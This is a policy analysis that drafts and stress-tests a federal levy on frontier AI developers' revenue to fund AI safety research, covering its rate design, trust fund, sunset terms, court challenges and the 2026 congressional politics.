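A levy can also last without its payers' support. Since 2009, tobacco companies have paid fees, now $712 million a year, to fund the FDA centre that regulates them. They get little they want in return, but the fees have no sunset, so the companies would have to persuade Congress to repeal them. What payers get from a levy therefore matters most when it needs renewing.

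These are only a few cases, and the industries differ in size, influence and what they received. But in each case Congress renewed or revived the levy through a larger bill, such as the farm bill, the infrastructure law or a spending law. Congress renewed even the drug fees in 2022 as part of a law that kept the government funded. Hardly any legislator will fight for a separate bill about a small research levy.

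If Congress insists on a sunset, the levy should end on 30 September, when the fiscal year ends and Congress usually has to pass a funding bill anyway. Ten years is a better term than five because it halves the number of deadlines and covers two full rounds of five-year grants.

### What AI developers could get in return

If a research levy lapsed, the developers who pay it would notice little effect for years. A drafter who wants them to support renewal has to attach a benefit they would miss sooner.

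Faster review is the obvious candidate because it worked for drugs. Suppose a developer with $60 billion in annual revenue expects a new model to bring in a tenth of that. If government testing delayed the model's release by a month, the developer would lose $500 million in revenue, about eight times its bill under a 0.1% levy. But American developers don't generally need approval before they release a model, so there is currently little review to speed up. Faster review would become valuable if Congress made release depend on testing.

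Evaluation fees, not the research levy, would pay for faster testing. The FDA may spend drug fees on research only if it relates to drug review. The drafter could end the two AI charges on the same date, so that developers who wanted reliable testing would have a reason to support the bill that renewed both. Congress could still renew the evaluation fees alone, and developers would probably ask it to.

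The negotiations would also need limits on what developers can bargain over. The Congressional Research Service notes that critics worry about the impartiality of FDA's scientists as the agency comes to rely on fees. Developers could reasonably negotiate how quickly the government answers them, but if they also negotiated research topics every five years, they could press the government to drop the studies most likely to embarrass them.

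Some companies would value legal certainty more than speed. If the levy's research produced reliable safety tests, Congress could require courts to presume that a developer that used them properly had taken reasonable care. Developers would then want the research to continue, because outdated tests would give them weaker protection. But people harmed by a model would find it harder to win compensation. Developers would also press for tests that were easy to pass, so the researchers who design the tests shouldn't decide which ones give this protection.

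Paying one federal levy instead of several state levies is the easiest benefit for developers to tie to renewal. Congress could bar states from charging developers for AI safety research while the federal levy is in force. If the federal levy lapsed, the bar would lapse too, and every state could impose its own levy. Developers would then take a risk by waiting for the federal levy to expire, which they would not under an ordinary sunset.

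The threat of multiple state levies is weak today because only New York has such an assessment, and it pays mainly for supervision. The threat would grow if California or Illinois followed, and a large developer selling in every state might then prefer a single federal levy with a known maximum. But Congress can offer to replace state levies only once. The FRONTIER Act would override state duties on transparency and audits without asking developers to fund any research in return. If Congress also banned state levies without requiring research funding, it would have little left to offer developers in exchange for a federal levy.

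## A draft AI safety research levy, tested clause by clause

A federal research levy can avoid most of the failures of earlier ones and still fit on about a page. This draft assumes Congress passes it in 2027, in a bill that starts in the House. Its amounts, rates and dates are illustrative.

| Clause | Draft text | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | A company pays if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, still develops or sells such models, and had over $50 million in revenue in the last calendar year, counting affiliates. | Computation ties the payers to the risk, a link that Minnesota's tax on newspaper ink lacked. |
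| Base | The base is the company's revenue in the last calendar year from frontier models used by customers in the United States. The Treasury must issue a public rule for dividing bundled sales before the first payment. | Exporters escaped the harbour charge, and the European Commission lost because it put its method in the wrong document. |
| Rate | The levy raises $300 million a year, adjusted for inflation. Every company pays the same percentage, which is $300 million divided by the total base, up to 0.30%. If the Treasury publishes no rate by 30 June, last year's rate applies, or 0.20% in the first year. | A fixed sum, a maximum and a uniform rate should satisfy the majority in the telephone-fund case and most of the dissent's objections. |
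| Collector | The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects the levy on 1 October as a tax under the Internal Revenue Code, whether or not the research benefits the payer. | Payers can't sue to stop collection, as with the medical research levy, and the wording is as clear as the pipeline case requires. |
| Fund | Receipts go into a trust fund. This Act appropriates all of them, before any deduction, with no expiry date. Apportionment and automatic cuts do not apply. | The nuclear waste fund holds $51 billion that nobody can spend without a yearly vote. |
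| Spender | CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, awards 90% through open competition and peer review, and sets aside each grant's full cost when it signs. A non-profit Institute awards 10% the same way. If CAISI has committed less than 80% of its share 18 months after the fiscal year ends, the Treasury pays the shortfall to the Institute. | Officials control most of the money, as private nondelegation requires, but can't freeze it for good as they did at the health research agency. |
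| Permitted uses | The money pays for research on testing models for dangerous abilities, keeping them under human control, preventing misuse, and the dangers of the payers' own models. It may not pay for lobbying. Publishing has a separate account with at most 2% of the money. No official or payer may change or suppress a finding, but an official may withhold dangerous technical details. | A closed list avoids the telephone fund's open-ended "additional" services, and a small publishing budget keeps the levy unlike the mushroom one. |
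| Term | Developers make ten yearly payments, starting on 1 October 2028. If Congress has not voted on renewal by then, they make two more at no more than the last rate. Only the charge ends. | California's electricity research survived because only its funding provision expired. |
| Diversion | If Congress moves levy money to another purpose or blocks its use, the Treasury refunds that amount to the payers from general revenue. If general funding for this research falls below its 2027 level after inflation, the levy falls by the same percentage. | Connecticut's electricity customers had no right to get their money back, and a full suspension would let opponents end the levy with a small cut. |
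| Struck-down clauses | The rest of the Act stays in force, and general revenue pays any refunds. If a court bars grants to private researchers, government laboratories do the research. If it bars the Institute, CAISI awards the Institute's share. | The trial judge in the beef case stopped the whole levy over its advertising. |

The draft gives developers nothing in return. To win their support, Congress could bar states from imposing research levies while the federal one lasts.

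### When a large payer leaves

Only a few companies would pay this levy, so it has to survive the loss of one. Suppose, for illustration, that covered revenue totals $150 billion and a company with 40% of it stops developing frontier models.

| | Covered revenue | Rate | Levy raises | Bill for a company with $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the company leaves | $150 billion | 0.20% | $300 million | $60 million |
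| After, with a fixed rate | $90 billion | 0.20% | $180 million | $60 million |
| After, with a fixed budget and no maximum rate | $90 billion | 0.33% | $300 million | $100 million |
| After, with a fixed budget and a 0.30% maximum | $90 billion | 0.30% | $270 million | $90 million |

The draft follows the last row. Its maximum rate takes effect only when covered revenue falls below $100 billion, so that revenue can shrink by a third before research funding falls.

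The first year could be worse than the table suggests. The Treasury sets the rate in June, and if the large company went bankrupt before paying in October, the fund would collect only $180 million. The rate would adjust the following year, but CAISI shouldn't promise grants against money it hasn't received.

Having few payers also makes the levy easier to attack. If there were five, each would pay $60 million a year on average, enough to justify hiring lawyers and lobbyists just to fight it. The AI industry spent about $79 million on the 2026 midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Public Warning*. If spending that much again got the levy repealed, developers would recover the cost in just over three months.

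Heavy spending doesn't always win elections, though. Mint's *US midterms 2026* reports that technology billionaires and corporate groups spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Republicans who favoured large data centres, but the party lost both houses. Five large companies are also easy to bill and audit.

### Revenue, computing power or research spending

The best public figures on a developer's revenue come from Anthropic, which published its IPO prospectus in October 2026. Its revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, then reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*).

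A fixed rate of 0.20% on worldwide revenue would have raised about $9 million from Anthropic for 2025 and over $66 million for the first nine months of 2026. The draft fixes the total instead, so growth like this changes how developers split the levy but not how much researchers get.

These figures are more reliable than most numbers about AI companies, because investors can sue a company that misstates them in a prospectus. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that the third-quarter results are unaudited. Grandhi's *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (2026) reports that 5–7% of revenue between January and September came from customers who broke Anthropic's rules. Anthropic cut them off in August, so that income may not recur.

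Grandhi also reports that 48% of revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The Treasury's rule would have to specify whether the marketplace's cut counts and prevent two companies from paying on the same sale.

Other developers reveal less. OpenAI filed confidentially for its own share sale in June, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*, so outsiders depend on press reports of its revenue. xAI is part of SpaceX, and Google and Meta build their models into search, advertising and other products. Only the government could check an industry-wide figure like $150 billion, and only after developers filed returns.

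Still, Anthropic's accounts suggest that the base might be concentrated. Four quarters at its third-quarter revenue would total about $68 billion. If it billed 72% of that in the United States, as it did in the first half of the year, its covered revenue would be about $49 billion, or a third of the illustrative base, and it would owe about $98 million. The levy would add at most a fifth of a cent to the roughly four cents Anthropic lost on each dollar of revenue in the first half, before some large accounting charges.

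Profit would be a much worse base. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and pay no federal corporate income tax.

One advantage of taxing training compute rather than revenue is that contracts make the spending easier to predict. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, while many of its customers can cut their usage at any time. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.4 billion to serve paying customers. The other $6.5 billion covered training, research and everything else, so a tax collector would have to separate out the training costs.

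Training compute is also easier to hide. A developer could train abroad, or improve a finished model with methods that a statute written in 2027 doesn't count as training. Receipts from a compute levy would also fluctuate, since a developer may do one enormous training run one year and none the next. And a compute levy would look more like Minnesota's ink tax than a levy on revenue would.

Some economists object to the levy's base. Korinek, in *Future tax policy*, argues that governments need to distinguish final services from investment in productive capital, and training a model is an investment. He discloses an unpaid advisory position at Anthropic. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) opposes any tax on computing power and traces the idea to Bill Gates's 2017 proposal to tax robots. A levy on revenue doesn't fully answer Korinek's objection, because many of the payers'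 customers are businesses that use AI to produce other goods and services. At 0.20%, however, the distortion would be tiny.

A levy on research spending would reach a laboratory before it sold anything. Anthropic's proposals for regulation could also reach such a laboratory, because they would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A federal tax credit for research spending also gives companies a reason to report that spending in full.

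A levy on research would charge developers for their own safety research. If the statute exempted that work, developers would describe much more of their work as safety research.

Revenue is the best of the three because customers, cloud marketplaces and auditors all keep records of it. Its main gap is that it misses developers that give their models away. Other companies may earn billions by running those models, but nobody would pay the levy on that income because those companies didn't train them.

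### Five opponents and the first year's money

A developer that objects to the research on free speech grounds has to pay the levy before it can sue. Suppose it owes $120 million. It pays on 1 October, asks the IRS for a refund, and generally can't sue until the IRS refuses or six months pass. The fund therefore collects the full $300 million in the first year, and grants go ahead.

If the developer later wins only on publishing, the government owes it $2.4 million for that year. If a court decides that Congress can't make developers fund private researchers at all, the government could owe the payers up to $300 million for each year they can still contest. General revenue would cover these refunds, so researchers would keep their grants. Later levy money would go to government laboratories. The developer might sue to stop the grants rather than the tax. The pay-first rule is less certain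 to block that lawsuit, although courts rarely let taxpayers challenge spending.

A developer suing over delegation would have little to challenge, because the draft only has the Treasury divide one number by another. The Institute awards grants but, unlike the horseracing authority, can't bill or fine anyone. The fund again collects $300 million in the first year.

The developer would do best to challenge the rule on bundled sales. If the developer earned $10 billion from office software that included a frontier model, counting a third of that revenue instead of all of it would cut its levy by about $13 million. A court that rejected the rule could order a refund of only the disputed amount.

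Before the levy passes, a budget committee short of money could ask for another $75 million a year. Because the levy is an excise tax, official estimators would count only about $225 million of its annual income against $300 million of spending. Raising the levy to $400 million would cover the gap at a rate of 0.27%, but a quarter of the money would then go to the general fund. Finding a saving elsewhere would be better, because sending levy money to the general fund would encourage the next committee to take more.

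Suppose the committee blocks $100 million of the first year's money to pay for something else. Research gets at most $200 million that year, and the Treasury owes developers a $100 million refund, so the committee gains nothing. But the committee could cancel the refund in the same bill. Money committed in signed grants is harder to take, though CAISI would have signed few grants so early. Congress could give CAISI a few million dollars in 2028 to choose the first projects before the levy money arrives.

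The draft's worst weakness is that an administration could delay most of the research money by refusing to spend it. If developers paid $300 million, the Institute would get $30 million, but CAISI could leave its $270 million in the fund. The Treasury wouldn't have to transfer the shortfall, up to $216 million, until two and a half years after developers paid. Research would therefore get a tenth of the money in the first year, and less if the Treasury withheld the Institute's share and the Institute had to sue for it.

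Shortening CAISI's deadline from 18 months to six would bring the transfer forward by a year. CAISI would have less time to review proposals, but that is probably worth accepting if the levy starts under an administration that dislikes the research.

The administration might also decline to collect the tax. If the Treasury sets no rate, the default rate applies, but the IRS could announce that it won't enforce the tax. The Treasury made a similar announcement in March 2025 about a law that required American companies to report their owners. Large companies might pay anyway, since a later administration could try to collect the unpaid tax.

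The final opponent is a Congress that lets the term run out. Developers would make their tenth payment on 1 October 2037. If Congress had held no vote on renewal by the end of September 2038, they would pay up to the same inflation-adjusted amount that October and again a year later, so the first two years after the term would look normal. After that, signed grants would continue because CAISI had set aside their full cost, but there would be no money for new ones. Opponents could still end the levy on time, but only by winning a vote.

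### What the drafter has to give up

The draft gives up the government-speech defence for research papers to keep the findings independent. This raises the risk of large refunds, which taxpayers would pay rather than researchers.

The maximum rate involves a similar choice. With a maximum of 0.35% instead of 0.30%, research would have kept its full $300 million after the large payer left. A maximum of 1% would protect the budget against almost anything, but a company with $30 billion in revenue could then owe as much as $300 million if the others left. A court might also question whether so high a maximum limits the levy. The total is also fixed, so if researchers needed $1 billion for large experiments, CAISI could not raise that much without a new law.

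A permanent levy would be better for research than a ten-year one, but a sunset clause wins votes. If legislators ask for further concessions, the drafter should usually offer a smaller levy rather than a shorter one. A levy of $150 million a year for ten years raises as much as $300 million a year for five, and it gives universities more time to train people and gives opponents fewer chances to block a renewal.

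The low revenue threshold helps against the claim that the levy taxes only a few speakers, but it also makes young companies pay, and they have less money and attract more sympathy from legislators.

### A state levy or a surcharge on supervision

If Congress won't pass a federal levy, a state could try its own, or Congress could add a research surcharge to a supervisory assessment. Either would probably raise less. If 12% of the $150 billion in covered revenue came from customers in California, the state's base would be $18 billion. A 25% research surcharge on a supervisory assessment of $100 million a year would raise $25 million a year. These figures are illustrative too.

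| | Federal levy | California levy | Assessment with a research surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for research | $300 million at 0.20% | $36 million at 0.20% | $25 million |
| What $300 million would require | The draft as written | A rate of 1.67% | $1.2 billion of supervision a year |
| Votes | Both houses and the president | Two thirds of each house, or a majority of voters | Both houses and the president, as part of a larger bill |
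| Can a payer stop collection by suing? | Generally not | Generally not | Yes, unless the law treats it as a tax |
| Greatest danger | A veto | Federal preemption | A cut in supervision |

California could act without the president, and a ballot measure would protect the earmark better than any federal statute can. But the Great American AI Act draft would, for three years, override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, according to the summary by Rep. Trahan's office. A levy on frontier developers might count as such a law. The draft would preserve laws of general applicability, so a state tax on all large computing businesses would have a better chance of surviving.

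The surcharge is probably the easiest to pass because it can be one line in a bill that Congress wants for other reasons, but its yield depends on the cost of supervision, which is unrelated to how much research is worth doing. The surcharge would raise almost nothing if Congress attached it to the FRONTIER Act's fee, which covers only registration. A larger surcharge would raise more but would make the assessment harder to defend as a fee.

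### The politics at the end of 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, and the new Congress meets on 3 January. They will have at least 54 Senate seats, according to WHYY's *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep*, but most bills need 60 votes there. President Trump can also veto any bill that passes, and overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 House members, according to Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026).

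Writing the levy as a tax could avoid the 60-vote requirement, because Congress can pass taxes and permanent spending through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. The tax and the appropriation would probably qualify, but the ban on editing findings and the peer review provision might not. Democrats could end up with a funded programme that lacks its main guarantees of independence, and they would still need the president's signature.

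Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that Trump has called the fear that AI will take over the world a hoax and written that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". His administration has relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders, but in June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). The administration has also demanded a share of Nvidia's chip sales to China.

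This record suggests Trump objects to standing rules more than to intervening in AI companies or taking their money. He would have more reason to object to the levy's purpose, since it would fund research into dangers he dismisses. He might still accept the levy as part of a larger bill he wanted. After the election he told Politico that he didn't want to spend the next two years "vetoing everything", according to AP's *Democratic sweep of Congress ushers in a new era*.

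Developers have shown more support for regulation than for a research levy. Each of the three leading developers has published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. Anthropic has also given members of Congress a draft bill under which developers could pay the outside evaluators who test their models, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. These payments would fund tests of each company's own models, but not research that everyone could use. News coverage of the bill mentions no research levy.

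Anthropic would find it awkward to call this levy unaffordable, because its chief executive has suggested a tax at fifteen times the rate. Its new shareholders couldn't easily force it to oppose the levy, since its seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. But Anthropic could still support a tax in principle while lobbying against the version before Congress. Developers that haven't suggested such a tax could oppose the levy with less awkwardness.

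In a poll that Ramzanali cites, 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies. The poll was about taxes in general, so it is weak evidence on whether those voters would want the money spent on safety research.

Most legislators who want to tax AI would spend the revenue on something other than safety research. Representative Greg Casar's token tax would pay for housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Senator Sanders would give money directly to Americans or let Congress decide how to use it (Thomson Reuters, *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*). Senator Ron Wyden has proposed an excise tax to help communities and workers affected by data centres.

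Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that legislators are arguing about which tax to impose before deciding what it should achieve. A research levy at least has a clear purpose, but it would compete with these tax proposals for the same revenue and the same committee's time. It might do better as part of one of them. A 3% tax on $150 billion of revenue would raise $4.5 billion a year, and reserving one fifteenth of that would cover the draft's whole research budget.
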